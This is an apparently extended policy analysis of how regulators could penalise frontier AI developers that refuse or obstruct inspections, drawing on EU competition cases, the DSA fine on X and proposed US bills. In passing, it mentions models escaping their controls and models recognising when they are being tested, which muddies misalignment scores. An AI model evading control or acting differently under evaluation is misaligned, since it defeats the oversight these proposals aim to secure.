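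The one-in-six figure applies only if the inspectors get in. A company that breaks a rule and then refuses the inspection pays the refusal penalty R and keeps its gain b. If R is smaller than b, which is $300 million here, the breach is profitable even if an inspector comes to every run, however large the fine for the breach. If discovery would cost the company this gain as well as the fine, refusal becomes cheaper once q passes about 0.81, not the 0.97 calculated earlier.

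The model assumes that an inspection will find any breach. If inspectors find only half of them, the authority has to inspect one run in three. The model also leaves out false accusations and any second round in which either side remembers what the other did. There are few enough frontier developers that an authority could inspect all of them, so the number of visits may matter less than what the inspectors manage to see.

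The expected utility model of deterrence treats a company as one person who thinks only about money, and this is its largest omission. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, checked this assumption by interviewing 410 chief executives of small organisations that ran nursing homes and comparing their answers with official compliance records. Executives who thought inspectors were likely to detect a breach complied somewhat better, but compliance did not vary with how likely or how severe they expected punishment to be. This suggests that an authority should not rely on the size of the fine alone. It does not show that large fines are useless, because nursing homes faced a narrow range of sanctions and the manager of a small home is unlike the board of a frontier developer.

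### Responsive regulation

In 1992 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to regulate companies whose motives differ or are unknown. Some managers obey the law because it is the law, some obey only when it is profitable, and many do each at different times. A regulator that only persuades will be exploited by companies that obey only for profit. One that punishes everyone will spend its time in court and make willing companies hostile, and those companies will then share advice on how to resist.

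Their answer, responsive regulation, is to begin with persuasion and escalate only if the company does not cooperate. They drew the possible sanctions as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases end. The next levels are a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution and temporary suspension of the licence, and the tip is permanent revocation. The regulator moves up while the company resists and back down when it cooperates. The strategy resembles tit for tat in game theory, in which a player starts by cooperating, retaliates at once against cheating and forgives as soon as the cheating stops.

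The upper levels of the pyramid make the lower ones more effective, because a company takes a request more seriously when the regulator can close its plant. The middle levels are needed because a regulator that can only order closure will seldom do so over a late document, and companies know this. Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that fines cannot stop a company that is indifferent to them, so the top of the pyramid needs sanctions that physically prevent the conduct.

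Tests of responsive regulation have produced mixed results. Jeroen van der Heijden, a professor of regulatory practice, reviewed them in *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020). According to his summary in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), he found 30 articles, out of more than 1,000, that measured performance directly, covering 24 cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the outcome depended on how officials applied it and on other reforms under way. The successes included higher tax revenue in Florida and energy savings at Chinese firms. Half of the favourable studies gave no numbers, and most studies took place within five years of the change, which may be too early to judge.

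Braithwaite is more confident. His *Responsive regulation* lists publications he considers evidence that the theory works, including a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime. Part of the disagreement may come from the theory's breadth. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, note that researchers had rarely tested it as a whole, and that it can be read as either tit for tat or a form of restorative justice. A study that supports one reading may provide little evidence about the other.

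Van der Heijden finds that the approach works better when the two sides meet repeatedly and when companies believe that the regulator will carry out its threats. A regulator and a handful of frontier developers will certainly meet repeatedly, but the developers may not believe the threats, since no authority has yet carried one out.

### A ladder for refused access

The pyramid has six steps when applied to a refused demand for access. The table shows the burden each step would place on the company and on others, and how soon it would affect the company.

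| Step | Who bears the cost | How fast it bites |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice with a deadline | The company's lawyers, and hardly anyone else | At once, but weakly |
| Published finding that the company refused | The company, through its reputation with customers, staff and investors | Within a day |
| Daily penalty | The company's shareholders | From the first day on paper; in cash only after any appeal, unless the law requires a deposit |
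| Exclusion from public contracts | The company, and the public bodies that use its models | At the next tender or renewal, often months away; within days if agencies must also suspend current contracts |
| Sales restriction | The company, and customers who built products on the model | Within days |
| Halt of training | The company, which goes on paying for idle chips and staff | Within hours, if someone can enforce it |

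The notice gives a company that misunderstood the demand, or whose lawyers are slow, a chance to comply without paying a penalty. It also records what the authority asked for and when, and every later step depends on that record.

Publishing a developer's refusal costs little and may hurt the developer more than its place on the ladder of penalties suggests. Executives whom Braithwaite interviewed after corporate scandals cared a great deal about their own reputation and the company's, even where the scandal had cost the company little money. Insurers, business customers and rival developers would also learn that the company had something it would not show. The effect is weaker if several developers refuse together, since none then stands out.

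Exclusion from public contracts suits governments that buy a lot of AI. It has little effect on a company that sells mainly to consumers, and it harms any agency that depends on the model. An authority could block only new contracts, but the penalty would then take longer to have an effect.

A sales restriction is a much heavier penalty. If a fifth of the example company's turnover came from the EU, losing that market would cost it about $27 million a day, four times the EU's largest daily penalty. It would also hurt customers who had no part in the refusal. A hospital or software firm that built its service on the model would have to find another supplier within days. These customers would put political pressure on the EU to lift the restriction, and a developer might count on that.

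A halt of training harms the public less than a sales restriction does, because nobody outside the company relies on an unfinished model. The developer can resume from the last checkpoint, but it loses time against its rivals, which may matter more to it than any fine. A halt also stops the activity that inspectors cannot see, whereas a sales restriction may remove a product that other evaluators have already tested. These are good reasons to impose a halt before a sales restriction when the demand concerns a run in progress. European law is a reason for the opposite order, because it applies more clearly to models on the market than to models in training. An authority that orders a halt also needs a way to verify that training has stopped.

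The ladder of penalties needs a timetable as well as an order. If the penalty rose one step a week, a developer that ignored the notice would face the last step five weeks later, while a three-month training run was still under way.

### Broken seals and deleted messages

European competition law has the longest record of punishing companies for obstructing inspectors. European Commission officials may enter a company's offices to look for evidence of a cartel. If the company breaks a seal or produces incomplete records, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of turnover, compared with up to 10% for the cartel itself.

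In May 2006 officials searched the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a large energy company. They could not finish in one day, so they locked the selected documents in a room and put a plastic seal on the door. The seal shows the word "VOID" if anyone removes it, and the next morning the word was visible. In January 2008 the European Commission fined the company €38 million, or 0.14% of its turnover. The company argued that the seal might have been defective, but it lost its final appeal in November 2012, six and a half years after the search (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice confirms that E.ON Energie AG must pay*, 2012).

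The Court of Justice of the European Union followed the same reasoning as the formula above. It held that a company could escape a fine of up to 10% of turnover by removing evidence, so the penalty for breaking a seal must be large enough to deter it. The court nevertheless found that the company's fine of €38 million, or 0.14% of turnover, was not excessive, which was the question before it. Yves Bot, an Advocate General who advised the court on the case, noted that the Commission could have fined the company more than €253 million for the seal and up to €2.7 billion for the suspected cartel. He thought the gap showed how much a company could gain by breaking a seal. If the penalty is €38 million and the possible cartel fine is €2.7 billion, tampering is profitable when the chance that the room holds decisive proof is above 1.4%. Nobody established that anyone had entered the room, and the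 Commission accepted that the breach might have been negligence.

The case of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) moved faster. During an inspection in March 2023, a senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The inspectors' forensic specialists noticed, and IFF immediately admitted the deletion and helped recover the messages. In June 2024 the European Commission fined it €15.9 million. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) explains that officials began at 0.3% of turnover and halved it for cooperation. It also states that a company must not find it worthwhile to risk a procedural fine to avoid a larger one for the underlying offence.

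The fines fall short of that principle. The table applies the percentages from four obstruction cases to the company with $50 billion in turnover.

| Company and year of fine | What it did | Fine | Share of turnover | Same share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON Energie, 2008 | Broke a seal | €38 million | 0.14% | $70 million |
| Suez Environnement, 2011 | Broke a seal | €8 million | 0.065% | $33 million |
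| Energetický a průmyslový holding | Opened a blocked email account and diverted messages | €2.5 million | 0.25% | $125 million |
| IFF, 2024 | Deleted messages | €15.9 million | 0.15%, after a 50% reduction | $75 million |

A developer that expected to pay $70 million for refusing inspectors and $50 million for admitting them would refuse once q, the chance of a $1.5 billion fine for the breach, passed 1.3%. It might reasonably expect the authority to set that fine well below the maximum too. If the fine were $150 million, refusing would still be cheaper once q passed 13%. The fines officials have imposed in earlier cases matter more than the statutory maximum, and in competition law the highest of these four fines was a quarter of the 1% maximum. However, none of the four companies kept the inspectors out altogether, and an outright refusal could bring a larger fine.

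Companies have paid even less for failing to answer written questions. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Eurofield, a French maker of sports surfaces, for an incomplete reply to an information request. It was the first such fine in an antitrust investigation under a 2003 regulation, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Eurofield SAS and Unanime Sport SAS for providing incomplete information*. White & Case's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request* reports that officials warned the company in October 2023 that its first answer was probably deficient, and that its next answer was also incomplete. The fine came 23 months after the warning. The AI Act's information requests work in much the same way.

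In some older cartel cases, the Commission punished obstruction by increasing the fine for the cartel instead of imposing a separate one. That approach has a weakness for AI inspections, because the increase applies only if the authority proves the underlying breach, which the obstruction may have made impossible.

### The fine on X

The closest example of a penalty for refusing access to a technology company's systems is part of the €120 million fine on the social network X. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to let qualified researchers study their public data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of the fine to X's failure to give researchers this access.

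Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, uses the decision to show how X kept researchers out without openly refusing access. From August to November 2023, researchers could pay up to $5,000 for commercial access or write to an unpublicised email address, which never led to an approval. X then introduced an application form, but approved nobody before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May. It rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, although their research concerned risks inside it. A frontier developer could stall evaluators in similar ways, so an access rule has to treat unreasonable conditions and long silences as refusal.

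The European Commission's case against X took two years, and almost 17 months of that passed between the preliminary findings and the fine, according to Slaughter and May's *X fined €120m for breaches of EU Digital Services Act*. The decision gave X 60 working days to say how it would fix its verification badges and 90 to present a plan for researcher access and its advertising archive, and X faced daily penalties if it failed, according to the Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations* reports that X appealed in February 2026.

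X did change its position. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) reports that the Commission rejected X's first set of remedies as inadequate and accepted a revised one in July 2026. X promised free access, quicker decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to collect public data themselves. The Commission gave X six months to carry out the plan, followed by an outside audit, according to *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of the audit arrangements. If X keeps to the timetable, researchers will get proper access in January 2027, more than three years after the duty began to apply.

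Even when a company grants access, that access may be less useful than it sounds. Bekavac and Palmieri compared the data from Meta's and TikTok's research tools with what users saw on their screens. On Instagram, a rule that excluded smaller accounts removed 49% of the posts users had seen. TikTok's tool showed 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok sent to a web browser. An authority that lifts a penalty as soon as a company announces access, without checking what the access shows, may gain very little.

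### Can rich companies treat fines as a price?

Critics of fines argue that a rich company will pay them and carry on, and the X case gives them some support. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the fine was lower than expected and that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Elon Musk's wider businesses. But the Commission addressed the decision to Musk and the holding company X.AI Holdings as well as to X, as Fabbri notes, so it had a legal theory that could have supported a larger fine.

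A company will pay a penalty rather than comply if the penalty is less than what it gains by refusing. Suppose that keeping inspectors out lets a developer release its model earlier, and that this is worth $10 million a day. The developer will pay a fine of $6.85 million a day for as long as the authority collects it. Fines tied to turnover are particularly weak against frontier developers, because investors value these companies for the revenue they expect in the future. A fine of 3% of this year's sales may be a trivial share of what the owners think winning the AI race is worth.

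A rising penalty is harder to budget for. Suppose it starts at 1% of average daily turnover and doubles each week. For the example company, the daily penalty would start at $1.4 million and pass the $10 million gain in the fourth week. The total would reach about $300 million after five weeks and $1.2 billion after seven. In the eighth week the daily penalty would exceed the company's daily turnover, and a court would probably stop it as disproportionate before then. Beyond that limit, the ladder needs sanctions that a company cannot pay its way out of, such as a ban on sales or training.

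Disclosure may also work where fines do not. Fabbri argues that large platforms probably worry more about the public learning how they work than about current fines. If so, publishing a refusal and the evidence for it could be an effective penalty even though it costs little. But the same fear gives a developer a stronger motive to refuse inspection, so publication should cover the fact of the refusal and not the company's secrets.

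### Does a slow ladder reward delay?

Graduated sanctions give a company time, which a developer in a race wants. If the first steps are mild, it can go through them all, finish its training run, and comply just before the severe one. Tit for tat also assumes that the two sides will meet again on similar terms, which is a weak assumption if a single model could decide which company leads.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulators could move too slowly to keep pace with AI, and could also burden the industry too heavily. They suggested two ways to secure compliance: an authority with the power to identify and punish breaches, or a licence that a developer needs before it deploys a model and perhaps before it trains one. Under licensing, delay works against the developer, because a company that stalls does not get its licence. But licensing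 also requires every developer to get a permit in order to deal with the few that refuse to comply.

A ladder can remove most of the reward for stalling without going that far. The authority can count the daily penalty from the original deadline, even if it charges nothing until the third step. A developer that used all five weeks would then owe about $240 million at the EU's maximum daily rate, so the early steps would no longer be free. The authority can shorten the steps when the evidence is about to disappear, and it can start a company that refuses a second time at the step it last reached. A halt of training, if the authority can enforce it, directly addresses the motive for stalling, since the run does not advance while the lawyers negotiate.

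Evidence on whether to start harshly is thin. Van der Heijden's review found that an initial fine can show that a regulator is serious, and that where the rule of law is weak, companies may take a gentle start as a sign of weakness, so regulators may need to "go hard, go early". It also found that harsh treatment can make companies that already distrust the regulator more hostile. These studies looked at tax offices, factories and food inspectors, not at a few very rich companies that each believe the others will not wait. An authority that acts within days will also sometimes punish a company whose objection to the demand was sound, so quick independent review of each step matters more the faster penalties rise.

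The daily penalty also loses its force if the company doubts that it will have to pay. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in its court challenge, and that the Commission said it would defend its decision. A developer with a government's support may think it is unlikely to have to pay. In the example, even a $1.5 billion fine is no longer enough once the developer puts the chance of paying below 23%.

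## What should set off a sanction?

A developer that wants to avoid a penalty will often dispute the event that triggered it before disputing the amount. This trigger condition can be procedural, quantitative or evidential. A procedural trigger is a failure in the inspection itself, such as a missed deadline, denied access or a false answer. A quantitative trigger is a threshold, usually for compute or spending, that the developer crossed without reporting it. An evidential trigger is a finding about the model, such as a dangerous capability or an incident in which it escaped its controls.

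### Missed deadlines and refused entry

An authority can see for itself that a developer has missed a deadline, and a judge can check the evidence without knowing anything about machine learning. A developer cannot hide a missed deadline by refusing access, because refusing access itself sets off the sanction.

Disputes over whether a developer has given enough access are mostly about the meaning of adjectives in the rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require the largest developers to hire a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. Developers would have to give the assessor "timely" access to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for its work, and could impose security rules if these were "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets. A developer that takes three weeks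 to find a file could claim to have complied. A fixed number of days would leave less room for dispute. The assessor would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, which would give a court a written record.

Procedural triggers can still be wrong. A demand may go to the wrong office, a file transfer may fail on the last day, or legal privilege may cover the documents. False statements are the hardest to judge, because someone has to know the truth and often show that the company knew it too. The FRONTIER Act would punish only knowing inaccuracies in the reports that developers must publish about new models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An authority could therefore penalise a missing answer at once but would usually need a court to penalise a false one.

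### Compute thresholds

Legislators like compute thresholds because engineers can estimate a run's compute before it begins, from the number of chips and how many days they will run. The FRONTIER Act uses 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as California's SB 53.

The developer knows how much compute a training run used, and a cloud provider that rents out the chips can estimate it, but most outsiders have to rely on the company. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had already published a piece on Claude Sonnet 3.7 when Anthropic contacted him to say that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model. The parties can also argue about what to count. The FRONTIER Act would count the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but it does not mention compute used to generate training data with an older model.

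The larger problem is that compute thresholds become outdated. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Most of a leading developer's models for the year would therefore fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, the company would still be covered and would have to publish a safety framework. But the framework would have to cover only the models above the threshold, and the government could use the bill's emergency powers only against those models and some of their descendants.

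Compute thresholds become outdated because developers learn to get more capability from each operation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less compute in its main training stage than its predecessor, although continuing the earlier trend would have taken it to 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take about 10^25 in 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. That would spare small companies as compute gets cheaper, but officials could not lower the threshold to cover capable models trained with less compute.

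Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, combined with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Spending is easier to check than compute because it appears in a company's accounts. The FRONTIER Act also uses spending, requiring annual audits of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. A start-up that spends several billion dollars of its investors' money before selling anything would therefore escape the audit.

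OpenAI has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the main training stage. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use it to compare models. thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters, and that scores are hard to compare because companies split text into units differently. Kaplan's figures support the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on the prediction measure, 0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better. But GPT-4.5 scored 137 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149, so a limit on prediction scores would have restrained the weaker model first.

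A company can cross a numerical threshold without being dangerous, so crossing one should trigger only a mild consequence, such as a duty to notify the authority. The FRONTIER Act follows this approach with a $10,000 daily penalty for developing a model without a current registration. The penalty may be too mild, since a year without registering would cost $3.65 million, about 1% of the annual AI spending of the smallest company in that tier.

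### Dangerous capabilities and incidents

Evidential triggers come closest to what the public cares about, but they are the hardest to observe. Staff and embedded evaluators may notice a dangerous ability or an escape from a test, and so may a victim, as Hugging Face did. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", such as stolen weights or loss of control over a model. The 72 hours would start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A company with poor monitoring would therefore have a later deadline than a careful one, and a company that preferred not to know might never have a deadline.

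Experts can dispute a capability finding for months. Tests can exaggerate the danger or miss it. A model can pass an exam on viruses without being much use to somebody trying to grow one. Kaplan reported that automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell as Anthropic's models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, but he warned that the models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

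Sanctions triggered by evidence of danger also depend on access. The FRONTIER Act would require an assessor who concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend a model only after finding, or at first preliminarily determining, that it poses such a risk. A developer could therefore avoid suspension by keeping the assessor out, just as it could avoid a European order to reduce a systemic risk. Congress could close this gap by making a long refusal of access a ground for suspension in itself, so that officials would not have to guess at a danger they have not been allowed to examine.

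### How often a trigger is wrong

Suppose an authority and its evaluators make 200 access demands a year and developers refuse four of them. Suppose also that the trigger catches 90% of the refusals and wrongly flags 5% of the other 196 demands. In an average year, it would flag 3.6 real refusals and 9.8 cases in which the developer did nothing wrong, so only 27% of the flagged cases would deserve a penalty.

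The trigger performs this badly because refusals are rare. Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when there are 49 innocent cases for every guilty one. The mistakes would also fall on the same few companies. If there were five frontier developers, each would face about two unjustified penalties a year and would soon have good reason to contest every penalty.

A second check would help. A reviewer outside the inspection team, with the same error rates as the team, could look at every flagged case. Alternatively, the authority could allow a ten-day cure period, in which nine out of ten wrongly flagged companies might clear up the problem, perhaps by sending the missing file again.

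| Design | Real refusals penalised | Companies wrongly penalised | Share of penalties deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| Trigger and second check | 3.2 | 0.5 | 87% |
| Trigger and cure period; no refuser gives in | 3.6 | 1.0 | 79% |
| Trigger and cure period; half the refusers give in | 1.8 | 1.0 | 65% |

The bottom row has a lower share of deserved penalties than the two above it, but it may be the best result, because two developers gave access without being penalised. The system's purpose is access, so the share of deserved penalties is a poor measure of how well it works.

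The second check would work less well in practice than the table suggests. Those figures hold only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the inspectors', and two people reading the same file tend to make the same mistakes. If the check removed only half of the false flags, 40% of penalties would be deserved. The check also doubles the number of real refusals that escape, from 0.4 a year to 0.8. A cure period loses no real refusals, but it gives each refuser ten more days.

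A cure period suits procedural triggers, since a company that accidentally missed a deadline can quickly fix the mistake. It helps less with a disputed capability finding, which a company can't resolve by submitting a missing document, so a second check is more useful there. A more precise definition of refusal would help in both cases. If the trigger wrongly flagged 1% of compliant cases instead of 5%, two-thirds of the penalties would be deserved even before any review.

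### The American proposals

None of the American proposals is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers their scope and timing uncertain because government is divided.

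| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Clock | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, access duty | A very large developer denies a licensed assessor timely access | A court, after the US or a state attorney general sues | No number of days for granting access | Up to $1 million a day, and a possible injunction |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders | Provisional order lapses after 45 days at most; final order after 90, renewable | Suspension or restriction of the model; up to $10 million a day for disobeying |
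| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Failure to take part in federal testing of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Department of Energy runs the programme | Programme to start within 90 days of enactment | At least $1 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluator reports within 72 hours | Judge can block the model's release or use |
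| Amodei's principles | Unacceptable risk; capability ahead of safeguards; completion of a new frontier model | Government, through a set administrative process | 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor | Block on release, training or internal use |

The $1 million daily penalty for refusing an assessor is a maximum, and the attorney general has to sue to collect it. The company with $50 billion in turnover would spend $50 million on admitting inspectors, and even the maximum penalty would exceed that cost only after 50 days. The assessor "may" report a violation but does not have to, and an assessor that depends on the developer's fees might prefer not to.

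The emergency powers are stronger and come with more protection for the developer. The Secretary of Commerce must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the risk is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary carries the burden of proof and must decide within 30 days of the request. Wilfully violating an order could bring up to ten years in prison. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that these orders would be the only means any federal official would have to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

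Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill in September 2025. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and architecture details on request, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a minimum fine of $1 million a day. A minimum matters because officials usually impose fines far below the maximum, as they have in European competition cases. But with its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, this bill, too, would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

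Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft bill in October. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each large developer, and the developer could pay them as long as this didn't affect their independence, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). To justify blocking a model, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The casualty and damage thresholds are the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, while Anthropic's draft would require the Secretary to persuade a judge first. In June, Anthropic had also proposed fines tied to global revenue that would increase with repeated violations.

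Amodei's principles of November 2026 go further because they cover training and internal use as well as release. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he would require a risk assessment before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally, testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and embedded evaluators. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the government could also stop training if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

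The waiting period requires less judgement than the other principles. It starts when a company finishes training a new frontier model, whether or not anyone has found a danger. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing it to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work. Someone would still have to decide which models count as new frontier models, and a developer could try to avoid the wait by calling a new model a minor update.

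OpenAI published its own framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises it as a plan to write recent state laws into federal law and then override the states, make the country more resilient to attacks, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates models.

Other members of Congress want different triggers. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep a means of shutting their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would make any order to stop easier to carry out. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban "superintelligence", which they define partly as systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. The penalty would be up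 to 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot. A criminal court would need a precise definition, and this one would be hard to apply because models already exceed most people at some cognitive tasks and fail at others.

### What if the regulator is late?

Any law that relies on a government evaluator has to settle whether a developer can go ahead with its model or must wait when the evaluator misses its own deadline. That choice determines who bears the consequences of a slow or understaffed office.

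Suppose an office can examine four models a month and developers submit six. If silence means approval, two models a month are released unexamined. If silence means refusal, the queue grows by two models a month, and after a year 24 models are waiting, which is six months' work. The office is equally short of staff either way, but the rule on silence determines whether the public bears the risk or developers bear the delay.

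Approval by default also rewards stalling, since a developer can use up the review period by answering slowly. Legislators can prevent this by pausing the review period whenever a lawful access demand is overdue. They would also have to fund the office properly, since a later Congress could make the law ineffective by cutting the office's budget.

Under refusal by default, an administration that disliked a company could hold up its model by doing nothing, and the company would have no decision to challenge in court. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* raises a concern about this kind of arbitrary power, although its example is a government that shuts down models whose output it dislikes. One remedy is to let the developer ask a judge for a decision once the deadline has passed, so that the court can review the delay itself.

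The American proposals differ on what happens if the regulator does not act. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, so a slow office could hold up a release. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers could release a model unless somebody acted to stop it, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse if officials did not follow it up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's waiting period would end automatically unless a qualified agency extended it. That would protect developers from an idle regulator, but 90 days may not give a busy regulator enough time.

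### Capture and queues

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, objects to any system in which models wait for approval. In August 2026 he called one such plan a "DMV for AI", after the state offices, notorious for their queues, that issue American driving licences. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted that testing before release would take years, let China win and end in regulatory capture, with the regulated companies controlling the regulator.

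The argument about queues is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which does not make a release wait for an assessor's approval, than against a law under which silence means refusal. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* makes a more specific criticism, that too few organisations may qualify as assessors. The bill's text supports this concern. Every very large developer would have to hire an assessor within a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. If that assessor could take only one client and no others qualified, the remaining developers would break the law through no fault of their own and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Congress could prevent this by excusing a developer that can show it tried to hire every licensed assessor.

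The charge of capture is partly about motive. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A company can propose a good rule for selfish reasons, so the rule's effect on smaller rivals matters more than the motive. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to hire an assessor only if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which exempts nearly all smaller rivals.

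Clauses that limit other authorities are better evidence of self-interest. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from acting to suspend a model. Lobbying would be cheaper for a company that had to persuade only one department. Amodei has since said that a federal law should be a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. thezvi agrees with him on this but doubts that the proposed risk assessments and audits would constrain companies, because a company could write a report that satisfies the law without revealing much.

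### Is the threshold too high?

TechSpot mocked Anthropic's draft for apparently accepting a model that caused $999 million in damage and killed 49 people. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) cites critics who say the draft lets technology companies decide how many deaths are tolerable. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds, so the complaint applies to it too.

The figures for damage and deaths describe what a model could foreseeably cause, so the government could act before anyone died, and ordinary law on negligence and fraud would still apply to smaller harms. But a trigger that depends on a forecast is hard to prove. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. To impose a sanction after the break-in at Hugging Face, officials would have had to persuade a judge that the next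 one could be far worse, using evidence held mostly by OpenAI.

The Cato Institute defends the approach, though not necessarily the exact figures. It wants the clearest possible threshold, because officials can exploit grey areas, and it wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. Critics on the other side think even Amodei's broader plan is too weak. Casar responded to it by saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

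A high threshold for stopping a model would be easier to defend if the threshold for inspecting one were low. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet this condition, since an assessor could demand records without showing that the model is dangerous. But a developer that refused could lose at most $1 million a day unless a court ordered it to comply, and its model would stay on the market.

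## Can penalties for refusing inspection be automatic?

Part of the process can be automatic. In each of the regimes described here, a person or a board first decides that somebody has refused an inspection. A rule then sets the penalty and its date, and the penalty takes effect unless someone steps in. American law treats foreign companies, stockbrokers and drug makers this way, and the UN Security Council did the same to Iran. American courts make it harder to impose fines this way.

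### The audit-inspection trading ban

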